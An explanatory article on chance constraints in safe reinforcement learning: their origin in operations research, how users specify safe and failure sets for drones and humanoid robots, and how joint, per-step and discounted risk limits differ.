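# Chance constraints for safe reinforcement learning: safe sets, failure sets and acceptable risk

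## Reinforcement learning and the origin of chance constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid outcomes that its user forbids. When outcomes are partly random, no agent can guarantee this, so the user may instead set a limit on the probability of failure, called a chance constraint. Chance constraints originated in work on heating oil supply in the 1950s and reached reinforcement learning about forty years later.

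### A drone in a room

As an example, a small drone has to fly across a room to a marked spot. The room contains pillars, shelves and an air vent that blows in unpredictable gusts. Ten times a second, the agent (here, the drone's control program) reads the *state* (the drone's position and velocity) and chooses an *action* (the rotors' power settings). The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, and this rule may be random. Because of the vent, the same settings from the same state may carry the drone a few centimetres to the left on one flight and to the right on the next.

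The standard theory assumes that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). A drone's state would break this assumption if it included only position. A drone hovering a metre from a pillar and one flying towards the pillar at three metres a second can have the same position, but the second is much more likely to hit the pillar, so the state has to include velocity too.

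After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task. The drone might earn 100 points for reaching the target and lose one point for every step it spends in the air. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a stochastic policy instead draws the action at random according to set probabilities.

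A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one flight, from take-off to the end. The *horizon* is the number of steps that count, so a twenty-second flight at ten decisions a second has a horizon of 200. Because the dynamics are random, one policy can produce many trajectories, so the learner compares policies by their average total reward. A drone that patrols a warehouse for ever has an infinite horizon, and its total reward could grow without limit. The usual remedy, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, is to discount later rewards. If each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and no reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 10.

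### Learning when the dynamics are unknown

An engineer who knew the drone's mass, the thrust of its rotors and the statistics of the vent could work out a good policy before the drone took off. Reinforcement learning can work without that knowledge, using only a record of the states the agent was in, the actions it took and the states that followed.

Unknown dynamics differ from random dynamics. A fair die is random, but its odds are known. A drone carrying a parcel of unknown weight may respond to its rotors deterministically, but the agent cannot predict the response until it has flown a little. Most real problems involve both. More flights will reduce the agent's uncertainty about the parcel, but not the randomness of gusts from a vent.

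Learning by trial and error puts the drone in danger because the agent has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the total reward that should follow from taking each action in each state. After each trial, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the state it reached. In the basic version of the method, the estimate for an untried action stays at its initial value, so the agent has to try the action to improve the estimate. Close to a pillar, some of those trials end in collisions. The danger is greatest at the start, when the agent has the least experience and experiments most.

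A drone can crash in a simulator without damage, but a policy trained there fits the simulator's dynamics, and the real drone may behave differently. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, judged that most applications were still simulations that took no account of safety. Training on the real machine requires some limit on failures during learning as well as afterwards. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to bound violations at every point of training, but enforcing safety can restrict exploration. For example, a drone that must always stay at least a metre from the shelves cannot learn how it handles in a narrow gap that it has to fly through.

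### What the user supplies and what the learner returns

Besides the reward, the user supplies a *safe set* and a *risk level*. The safe set is the collection of states the user permits. For the drone, it might contain every state in which the drone is inside the room and at least twenty centimetres from any pillar, shelf or wall. All other states form the *failure set*. The risk level is the largest probability of failure the user will accept, say one flight in a hundred. The user must also choose the horizon, because one failure in a hundred flights of twenty seconds is a much laxer standard than one in a hundred flights of an hour.

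In one definition of safety that Gu and colleagues report, people label states as safe or unsafe, and an agent counts as safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. A chance constraint is similar, but it allows the agent to reach an unsafe state with a probability up to the risk level.

The learner looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those that keep the probability of failure within the risk level, if there are any, and returns a policy. The user does not have to describe a route or foresee each gust. The user also does not ask for the lowest possible risk, because a drone could achieve that by staying on the floor and making no deliveries. The requirement applies only to the finished policy, so it does not limit how many drones the learner may break during training. A user who cares about that has to ask for safety during training separately.

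### From heating oil to error states

Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, trace the first chance-constrained programme (an optimisation problem, not software) to Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. Symonds worked for Esso Standard Oil, which had to schedule its production of heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recalled that the first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game. This meant planning for the worst winter the model permitted, however unlikely, and they thought such "clairvoyant malevolence" did not suit the weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but in some winters no plan within its resources could do so, and further inquiry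 showed that it had already fallen short on several occasions. The modellers therefore wanted to express the policy as a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", which led to a requirement that tolerates a stated frequency of failure.

In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) extended the method from oil to planning over time under uncertainty in general, and sought a solution in the form of a sequence of decision rules. In the 1972 account, such rules range from quantities fixed in advance to rules that base each period's decision on everything observed in earlier periods. A rule of the second kind is very nearly a policy in the reinforcement learning sense.

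To compute a solution, the planner had to turn the requirement about probabilities into a deterministic one. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, showed when this is possible. Suppose that winter demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. The requirement to meet demand in at least 95 winters out of 100 then becomes a requirement to hold about 116 units. This conversion depends on knowing the distribution. For a planner who knows the mean and the spread but not the shape, Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, proposed using Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, a bound that holds for any shape. In the same example, the planner would have to hold about 144 units. The extra 28 units guard against the worst possible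 shape, and Hillier warned that the bound would usually be much stricter than necessary.

These early formulations usually attached a separate probability to each requirement, which can mislead when there are many requirements. If each of ten depots has a one per cent chance of running dry, the chance that at least one runs dry can be as low as one per cent, if all the shortages fall in the same winters, or as high as ten per cent, if they never coincide. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) instead constrained the probability that all the requirements hold together. Hillier thought this form more suitable when the random quantities depend strongly on one another, though harder to solve. Most solvers of the time needed concave constraints, and Miller and Wagner found that the joint constraint often was not concave. Taking logarithms made it concave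 for one important class of problems, but they showed that the constraint was not concave in another model, where the coefficients themselves were random.

Chance constraints also drew criticism within operations research. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* appeared later in *Management Science*, which had also published the 1958 and 1959 papers. It compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, a rival method in which the planner pays for corrective action after the uncertain event has happened. The paper found little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and called the approach "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

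Control engineers were also often unsure of the dynamics themselves. In 1999 Schwarm and Nikolaou, in *Chance Constrained Model Predictive Control*, built chance constraints into a controller that plans several steps ahead, applies the first move, takes new measurements and plans again. They tested it on a simulated distillation column, whose response they estimated from 200, 500 or 1,000 noisy measurements, and the controller took account of how uncertain each estimate was. With the permitted probability of violation set at 0.01, it kept a temperature above its lower bound, while the standard controller broke the bound often and by a wide margin. Tightening the standard controller's bound did not solve the problem. The new method allowed for uncertainty in a model estimated from data, which brings it close to the problem a reinforcement learner faces. But it still assumed a linear model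 with normally distributed errors, and the experiments that produced the data ended before the controller started.

Geibel (2001) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, which proposed an algorithm for learning policies with limited risk. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) developed it in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* and made the link with chance constraints explicit. In their method, the user marks certain states as *error states*, such as a pressure at which a chemical plant may explode, and sets a threshold for the risk, meaning the probability of ever entering one. The agent first ignores reward and learns the lowest-risk policy it can find, which also indicates whether the threshold can be met. It then gradually increases the weight on reward, relearning each time, until the risk passes the threshold.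 The agent learns from samples, taken from a simulator or the real process, so it needs no equations for the dynamics and no assumption about how the randomness is distributed.

Geibel and Wysotzki's main test was a feed tank with random inflows, a problem that Li and colleagues had solved in 2002 with chance-constrained programming. The controller had to hold the outflow near a target for sixteen steps while keeping the tank's level within limits. With a ten per cent chance of failure allowed, the learned policy's squared deviation from the target was 0.02, against 0.048 for the earlier solution. Much of that gain probably came from feedback, because the learned policy used the tank's current level to choose each outflow, while the earlier solution fixed all sixteen outflows in advance. When the agent also had to fix its outflows in advance, its squared deviation rose to 0.062, worse than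 the earlier result. The method's real advantage was on a harder version of the tank, with nonlinear dynamics and inflow concentrations that clustered around two values, which the older technique could handle only with difficulty. The lowest risk the agent achieved on that version was 6.2 per cent, so it found no policy that met a five per cent limit.

Geibel and Wysotzki's method applied more widely, but they could not guarantee its performance in advance and could only estimate it from test runs after learning. Their agent also entered error states freely as it learned, which did no harm because the tank was simulated. In their survey, García and Fernández (2015) accordingly place the work among methods that change what the agent optimises rather than how it explores. Later research has tried to address both problems. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres,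 Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies for humanoid and aerial robots under constraints that include a required probability of avoiding collisions. They prove a bound, which holds with high probability, on how far the agent can violate its constraint throughout training. The bound has two parts, the systematic error in the learner's estimates and a term that shrinks towards zero as the number of trial runs grows.

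## How a user defines a safe set or a failure set

Most methods that use a chance constraint, like Geibel and Wysotzki's, rely on the user to mark the dangerous states. If the user leaves out a hazard, the agent can satisfy the constraint and still run into that hazard in every episode.

### Inequalities and signed functions

Every state belongs to either the safe set or the failure set. Users define these sets by writing conditions, because they can't sort infinitely many states, such as a drone's possible positions and velocities, one by one. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, give the usual form. Each requirement becomes a function g of the state x, and x is in the safe set if g(x) ≤ 0 for all of these functions and in the failure set if any of them is positive.

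Mestres and colleagues used four such requirements when they trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to walk:

| Quantity | Permitted values | As inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the base (roughly the pelvis), z | at least 0.67 m | 0.67 − z ≤ 0 |
| Roll (sideways lean), φ | within 0.35 rad (20°) of upright | φ − 0.35 ≤ 0 and −φ − 0.35 ≤ 0 |
| Pitch (forward or backward lean), θ | within 0.5 rad (29°) of upright | θ − 0.5 ≤ 0 and −θ − 0.5 ≤ 0 |
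| Centre of pressure | inside the support polygon | signed distance to the polygon ≤ 0 |

The centre of pressure is the point where the ground's combined push on the feet acts, and the support polygon is the area enclosed by the feet's contact points. Each run lasted ten seconds, and the risk level was 0.1, so at most one run in ten should contain a violation.

These conditions are measurable stand-ins for a fall, which is presumably what the user wants to prevent. The reward for walking favours a base height of 0.793 m, so the limit lets the robot sink by about 12 cm. A safe set depends on the task as well as the machine. When the same team trained the robot to crawl, they required its base and head to stay at or below 0.2 m, so every permitted crawling posture is a failure under the walking specification.

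A signed function shows whether a state is safe and how far it is from the boundary, while a yes-or-no condition shows only whether it is safe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) defines the signed distance from a point to a set as the distance to the nearest point on the set's boundary, with a minus sign if the point lies inside the set. The signed distance to the failure set is therefore positive in safe states and negative in forbidden ones. The inequalities above use the opposite convention, in which a positive value means a violation.

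Mestres and colleagues defined the safe set for a small drone with a signed function, the clearance. For each obstacle, the clearance is the distance between the centres of the drone and the obstacle, minus the obstacle's radius, the drone's radius (5 cm) and a margin of 10 cm. The state is safe if the smallest clearance, over all the obstacles and the edge of the arena, is zero or more. For an obstacle with a radius of 20 cm, the clearance is 15 cm when the centres are 50 cm apart. When they are 30 cm apart, the clearance is −5 cm, so the drone is in the failure set even though it is still 5 cm from touching the obstacle.

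For the humanoid, a combined function would have to compare metres with radians. Its sign would be right, but its size would mean little until the user had put the quantities on a common scale. The measure that Hao and colleagues use to merge several constraints into one has the same limitation. It is zero throughout the safe set and rises towards 1 as violations grow, and one parameter determines whether it follows the worst violation or blends them all. The chance constraint depends only on the sign, but the size helps the learner because a yes-or-no signal gives little guidance once violations are rare.

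The constraint also applies only to the agent's recorded states. A drone that flies at three metres a second and makes ten decisions a second travels 30 cm between decisions, so it could pass through a thin partition without any recorded state being in the failure set. In some of the demonstrations that Chou and colleagues used, the straight lines between successive positions crossed the forbidden region. If the user widens the failure set by 15 cm on every side, a drone flying straight can no longer cross it between decisions.

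### Listing what is forbidden or what is permitted

The safe set and the failure set determine each other, so the user can define whichever is easier to describe. In a room with three pillars, the hazards are few and known, so listing the failures is easier. A humanoid can fall in many ways but uses a narrow range of postures in ordinary walking, so listing the safe postures is easier.

The choice matters most for situations nobody thought of. Suppose someone leaves a window open and the drone flies out into the garden. The garden is permitted if the user listed pillars, shelves and walls as failures, but forbidden if the user listed only positions inside the room as permitted. Computer security experts have long preferred to list permissions. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 advice to base access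 on "permission rather than exclusion". An error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, whereas an error in a list of exclusions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed.

Massacci doubts that this advice carries over to machines that control physical objects. If a computer refuses access to a file, nothing changes, but refusing control can be dangerous. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection. The system kept rebooting to restore the connection until the heating shut down, and residents spent a freezing week before someone reconnected it manually. A safe set only classifies states, so this trouble starts only when a designer attaches an automatic response to it. For example, a drone that cuts its rotors whenever it leaves the permitted states will crash if it enters a harmless state that the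 user forgot to permit.

A list of permissions also protects only against changes that its variables record. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), which discusses how to specify the conditions in which an automated vehicle may operate, warns that roads can change while a fixed map of permitted roads stays the same. Likewise, a safe set based on the drone's position and the original floor plan will not exclude the space occupied by a ladder that someone leaves in the middle of the room. Connected Places Catapult also recommends permitting only conditions that the vehicle can predict before it enters them. A rule that allows motorways but excludes being overtaken does not meet this requirement, since another driver may overtake at any moment. Similarly, a drone's user should not make "no gusts" part of the safe set, because the drone has no control over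 the vent.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, automate the cautious default of treating unfamiliar situations as failures. Their robot plans with a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of its actions. The training data can cover only some of the ways a Jenga tower can collapse, for example. In a simple driving example, the data contained no case of a car entering one of the forbidden regions, and when a planned path led there, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Seo and colleagues therefore train several predictors and add to the failure set every situation in which they disagree by more than a threshold. They choose the threshold so that the disagreement falls below it in a stated share of familiar situations. This limits false alarms but not the number of real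 hazards the robot misses, because nobody has a collection of unfamiliar hazards to test it on.

### Harm that depends on the past or escapes the sensors

Some harms can be identified only from a sequence of states. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, give the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period exceeds a limit. A reading of 60 km/h may or may not violate this limit, depending on earlier readings. They therefore label trajectories and partial trajectories as "safe" or "unsafe".

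Another remedy is to add a memory variable to the state. To limit a car's average speed since the start to 50 km/h, a user could add the distance travelled, d, in kilometres and the time elapsed, t, in hours. The condition is then d − 50t ≤ 0, and the policy can slow the car down as d approaches 50t. Sometimes a suitable variable already exists. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) mentions an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. The remaining charge turns this limit on total energy use into a condition on the current state. Other limits require many more variables. To track the average speed over the latest minute at ten readings a second, the state has to include 600 past speeds.

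Labelling trajectories as safe or unsafe requires a rule that relates a trajectory's label to the labels of its segments. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024), a trajectory is safe only if every segment of it is safe. For example, if a car's average speed must not exceed 50 km/h, a car that averages 70 km/h for ten minutes and 30 km/h for the next ten meets the limit over the whole journey. The segment rule still makes the journey unsafe because the first ten minutes broke the limit. The condition d − 50t ≤ 0, where d is the distance travelled in kilometres and t is the time elapsed in hours, also makes the journey unsafe, unless the user applies it only at the end.

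Other harms depend on a part of the present state that the sensors do not measure. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, and counted it as a failure if the wax got hotter than 72°C. A controller with only a colour camera failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it succeeded every time. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the images did not show whether the wax was too hot. In a prediction gap, the failure is obvious once it happens, but the sensors give too little warning. For example, a camera can detect spilled rice, but not whether an opaque bottle has rice in it. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that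 then caused one. With a touch sensor added, it made that mistake only once.

Both experiments defined failure soundly, but they were limited by what the robot could observe. A user should therefore define the safe set by the real quantity, such as temperature, and then check whether the sensors reveal it. Overall accuracy is a poor check. A classifier using colour images was right about the wax 87 per cent of the time, but mostly because the wax was usually safe. Its accuracy was 63 per cent when safe and unsafe cases counted equally.

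### Failures that end the run and failures the agent can undo

A collision with a pillar usually ends a drone's flight, but a near miss does not. Mestres and colleagues put both in the failure set but stopped a run only on contact, so the drone could enter the 10 cm margin around a pillar and leave it again. If the user requires the whole trajectory to stay in the safe set, such a run still counts as a failure from the first violation, however quickly the drone recovers.

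If a user wants to tolerate brief losses of full clearance, the definition has to allow them. The user can add a memory variable that counts the steps since the drone last had full clearance, and forbid only counts above five. Alternatively, the user can drop the margin and forbid only contact, but then the learner can't learn from near misses.

The risk measure that Hao and colleagues propose adds up the violations along a trajectory, with less weight on later steps. Each violation further reduces the weight of everything after it. This reduction can be total, so that nothing after the first violation counts, as if the run had ended there, or so slight that repeated violations accumulate.

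### Learning the set from labels

Many failures are easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call a constraint explicit if a program can evaluate it with a formula, and implicit if the program has to learn the check. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats spilling a bag's contents as an implicit constraint and replaces g with a trained classifier. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user specifies a failure by supplying an image of it. The failure set then contains every situation whose similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold.

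A learned set still depends on a person's definition of failure. In the rice experiment, Kim and colleagues counted a spill only when more than five grains were visible outside the bottle, so a classifier trained on those labels learns not to classify five or fewer visible grains as a spill.

Labeling a whole run takes less work than labeling every moment of it, but gives less information. Suppose a run crosses five cells of a grid, the first and last of which are known to be safe, and a reviewer rejects it. At least one of the three middle cells must be forbidden, but the label does not show which. There are eight ways to mark three cells as safe or forbidden, and the rejection rules out only the one in which all three are safe. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) train a model to estimate which steps are responsible. The model gives each step a number, and the product of the numbers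 so far is the estimated probability that the run has not yet broken the constraint. A low number marks a step as a likely violation. Runs that overlap in different ways help to separate forbidden cells from safe ones, but if every run that visits one cell also visits another, no number of labels can show which of the two is forbidden.

### Inferring the set from demonstrations

A user who cannot describe the set may be able to demonstrate safe behaviour. Chou and colleagues assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's objective, and that the demonstrator takes the best safe route under that objective. If the demonstrator makes a detour where a straight line would have been better, something on the straight line must be forbidden. Their method generates many better routes that the machine could have followed, treats them as unsafe, and searches for failure sets that fit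 both these routes and the demonstrations.

A grid of 25 cells has about 34 million possible failure sets. Four demonstrations alone reduced the number to 256, and adding the inferred unsafe routes reduced it to three. No further demonstration could distinguish between those three, because no task had a better route through just one of the two doubtful cells. Chou and colleagues also proved that the method can identify with certainty only those forbidden states that lie within one maximum step length of the failure set's edge. Any route to the middle has to cross this outer layer, which is enough to explain why the demonstrator stayed away. If the agent moves at most 30 cm in a step and the forbidden area is a circle three metres across, the demonstrations can't establish whether the central 2.4 metres is forbidden.

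Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, found another ambiguity in methods that compare the states a demonstrator visits with those an unconstrained learner would visit. A good driver never hits a tree or enters a state from which the car can no longer avoid it. The demonstrations would therefore look the same whether the user had forbidden only hitting the tree or the larger set of all states from which a collision is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the methods recover the larger set, whose size depends on the vehicle. In tests with about 200 demonstrations from each of two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, the learned set was close to the obstacle itself for the agile car and larger for the sluggish one.

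A set learned from the sluggish car would therefore make an agile car needlessly cautious, and might leave it with no permitted route. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned set forbids. The method of Chou and colleagues tends instead to mark too few states as unsafe. It marks a state as certainly unsafe only if every failure set that fits the data includes it, so under the method's assumptions the set of marked states is never larger than the true failure set, and is often much smaller.

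Human demonstrators also make unnecessary detours, which can lead the method to classify a safe shortcut as unsafe. For people in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the demonstrated route's. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the probability they assigned to a route being unsafe fell steadily to zero. The errors were still larger than in any of their other experiments.

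### How a labelling error changes the guarantee

If the learned failure set wrongly includes harmless states, the true probability of failure is still within the risk level for any policy that meets the constraint. But the policy may earn less reward, and if the set is too large, there may be no policy that meets the constraint. If the learned set omits harmful states, the true probability of failure can exceed the risk level. For example, if the risk level is one per cent and the policy enters an omitted harmful region on five per cent of runs, the true probability of failure can be as high as six per cent, even though the policy enters the learned set on at most one per cent of runs.

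A classifier that labels states as safe or unsafe can have a low error rate and still allow frequent failures, because the agent does not visit states at random. Training steers the agent toward high reward, including through unsafe states that the classifier labels safe. If the classifier is wrong about one state in a thousand and that state lies on the most rewarding route, the agent can fail on every run.

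Errors in the labels of whole runs distort the risk in a similar way. If reviewers miss one failed run in five, a policy that appears to fail on 1 per cent of runs actually fails on 1.25 per cent. If they also wrongly label 2 per cent of good runs as failures, even a perfect policy appears to fail on 2 per cent, so no policy can appear to meet a 1 per cent limit. Low and colleagues report that TraCeS improved on other methods even with noisy or inconsistent labels, but users still need to check at least some runs against a more reliable measurement to find out how often their own reviewers are wrong. Kim and colleagues had such a measurement for the wax because they took their labels from the infrared camera, even for the robot that acted only on colour images.

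## What the chance constraint requires

Two users who choose the same safe set, horizon and risk level can still permit very different risks, depending on which starting states the risk limit covers, whether it applies to whole runs or single steps, and whether late failures count in full.

### The formal problem

Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the states in one run, r₀, r₁, …, rₙ the rewards, and δ the risk level. The learner looks for the policy that solves this problem:

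maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ]

subject to P(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ are all in the safe set) ≥ 1 − δ

E stands for the average over runs and P for the probability. The second line is a *joint chance constraint*, because a single limit covers all the steps together. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) calls a policy that meets this constraint "(1 − δ)-safe". If δ is 0.01, on average at least 99 flights in 100 must contain no unsafe state.

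The reward and the constraint can have different horizons. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) includes a task in which a car earns reward for driving fast and for following another car closely, which reduces wind drag. The discounted reward continues indefinitely, but the constraint requires a minimum gap for only 40 steps of 0.1 seconds each, or four seconds. Even the stricter of the two risk levels tested, 0.001, limits the risk only over those four seconds.

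The probability covers everything that varies between runs: the starting state, the randomness in the dynamics and, if the policy is stochastic, the agent's random choice of actions. It does not usually cover the learner's uncertainty about the dynamics, which Chen and colleagues treat as unknown but fixed. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) instead let some features of the dynamics, such as the mass of a payload, vary at random between runs. If the bound averages over payloads, a policy can meet a one per cent limit even if the robot always fails with the heaviest one per cent of payloads, provided it never fails with the others.

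### Which starting states the bound covers

The same loophole exists for starting states. Suppose a drone takes off equally often from each of 100 pads. Flights from 99 of them never crash, and every flight from the other one does. The policy meets a one per cent limit on crashes on average, but not if the limit applies to each pad separately.

Mestres et al. and Chen et al. both apply the limit on risk to the average over starting states. Geibel and Wysotzki let the user choose a set of starting states and apply the limit to each one, while still averaging the reward. They tested this on a grid of 36 squares, with 11 error states along two edges. Each move had a 21 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction, and the limit on risk was 0.13. The policy with the highest reward exceeded the limit when it started from two of the other 25 squares. The policy with the lowest risk met the limit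 from all 25, and its average reward was only slightly lower, at 0.442 against 0.46.

Even with a single starting state, the constraint limits the risk at the start, not at every later moment. A drone that takes off with a one per cent risk of crashing may meet a gust that raises that risk to 50 per cent. This can happen on at most two per cent of flights, because otherwise these flights alone would push the risk at take-off above one per cent. The constraint still allows such flights, so a user who wants a low risk from every state the drone reaches has to require that separately.

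### Risk as an average total cost

Methods such as Q-learning estimate average totals, such as the total reward that follows an action. A probability of failure does not look like a total, but Geibel and Wysotzki proved that it can be written as one. For a run that starts in state x, their definition of risk is:

ρ(x) = P(sᵢ is an error state for some i, given s₀ = x)

The proof has four steps:

1. Add an artificial state, η, that is not part of the real system. One step after the agent reaches an error state, or a harmless final state such as the target, it moves to η and stays there for ever. In the usual term, η is *absorbing*.
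2. Charge a cost of 1 for the step from an error state to η, and nothing for any other step.
3. A run that enters an error state then costs exactly 1, because the agent leaves that state once and can never come back. Any other run costs 0.
4. If a quantity equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its average is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. Here p is the probability of entering an error state, so the average total cost equals ρ(x).

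For example, if 10 flights in 1,000 crash, the total cost is 10 and the average cost per flight is 0.01, which is also the share of flights that crash. A run incurs the cost when it leaves an error state, not when it enters one, so the formula also works for a run that begins in an error state. Such a run has a risk of 1 and a cost of 1.

The result lets an agent learn the risk of each action the same way it learns the reward. It holds only if each failed run receives a single, undiscounted penalty of 1. If a drone received a penalty of 1 for every step in the failure set, one flight could accumulate a penalty of 5, and the average penalty per flight would no longer be a probability.

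A failure need not end the run in Geibel and Wysotzki's feed tank, but they stopped the simulation at the first violation. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) instead lets the run continue and adds a variable that equals 1 only at the first unsafe state. A run can have only one first violation, so the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up to the total risk.

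### One limit for the run or one for each step

Many controllers use a *per-step chance constraint*, which requires each next state to be safe with a stated probability. This is easier to compute, but a small risk at each step can add up to a large risk over a run. If a drone has an independent 0.001 chance of failure at each step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so it fails on about 63 per cent of flights of that length.

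| Flight at ten decisions a second | Steps | Total risk if each step carries 0.001 | Even share per step of a total risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 200 | 18% | 0.00005 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 63% | 0.00001 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | almost 100% | 0.0000003 |

The 63 per cent is the worst case if the per-step limit holds in every safe state the drone might be in. Some authors apply the limit only to the share of all flights that are unsafe at a given step. The total then depends on how often the same flights are unsafe at different steps, as with the overlapping failures at the ten oil depots, and can be anything from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Lew and colleagues add that the problem is worst when nobody knows in advance how long the task will take.

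The last column of the table uses *Boole's inequality*, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Keeping the risk at each step below 0.00001 therefore keeps the total risk over 1,000 steps below 0.01. The planner can also divide the total unevenly. If the drone is near a pillar for only 20 steps, the planner could allow a risk of 0.0005 at each of them and almost none at the other steps.

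Boole's inequality is nearly exact if failures are rare and independent. Splitting an allowed risk of 0.01 evenly over 1,000 steps then gives a true risk of 0.00995. The inequality overstates the risk far more when unsafe steps come in clusters, because the sum of the per-step risks counts a run once for every unsafe step. If a drone that enters the failure set stays there for ten steps on average, a sum of 0.01 means that only one flight in 1,000 fails.

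Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) show in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that a method based on Boole's inequality can reverse the ranking of two policies. Over three steps, one policy has a 10 per cent chance of entering the failure set at the first step and staying there. Another has a 20 per cent chance of entering it, but only at the last step. The method adds up the probabilities of being in the failure set at each step, which gives 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. It therefore prefers the second policy, although that policy is twice as likely to fail.

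They also measured the loss in simulations. For a vehicle that had to avoid a forbidden area with 60 per cent probability, the method based on Boole's inequality found a policy with a cost of 5,822, compared with 4,122 for their exact method. In a fishing problem, the stock had to stay above a critical level for 100 steps with 75 per cent probability. No policy passed the test based on Boole's inequality, which would have wrongly made the problem look infeasible. The exact method found a policy that met the requirement and caught 130 units of fish.

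These risks are much higher than most users would accept, and less reward is lost as the limit becomes stricter. Chen and colleagues proved that the exact and approximate problems are the same when δ is zero. For a long horizon and a sufficiently flexible policy, the reward lost is at most about δ times the rate at which reward rises as the user relaxes the approximate constraint. That rate can be high when the constraint is hard to meet.

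According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the joint constraint is so hard to solve directly that most earlier work used approximations or extra assumptions. Mestres and colleagues recently developed theory that covers the joint constraint, but they trained their robots with an approximation based on Boole's inequality because learning tended to stall when the signal showed only whether a whole run had been safe. For the walking humanoid, which made 50 decisions a second, the risk level of 0.1 became an allowance of about 0.0002 per step.

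### How discounting hides late failures

Learners often discount future rewards, and discounting failures in the same way is convenient but understates the risk of later ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as only 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.007, of a crash, so a policy that was certain to crash at that step would pass a one per cent limit.

Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the discounted risk can never exceed the true risk, so any error underestimates the danger. They still considered using it because their algorithm may oscillate if it discounts reward but not risk. As a compromise, the agent can learn with the discounted risk and use the true risk to decide when to stop giving more weight to reward. On the grid, this produced the same policy as learning with the true risk.

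Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* that the discounted constraint limits a weighted average of the failure probabilities over all possible horizons, with less weight on longer ones. This average equals the probability of failing before a run ends, if each step has a one per cent chance of being the last. Such a run lasts about 100 steps on average, or ten seconds for the drone. This may be a reasonable model for a task that could end at any moment, but not for a flight that always lasts a minute.

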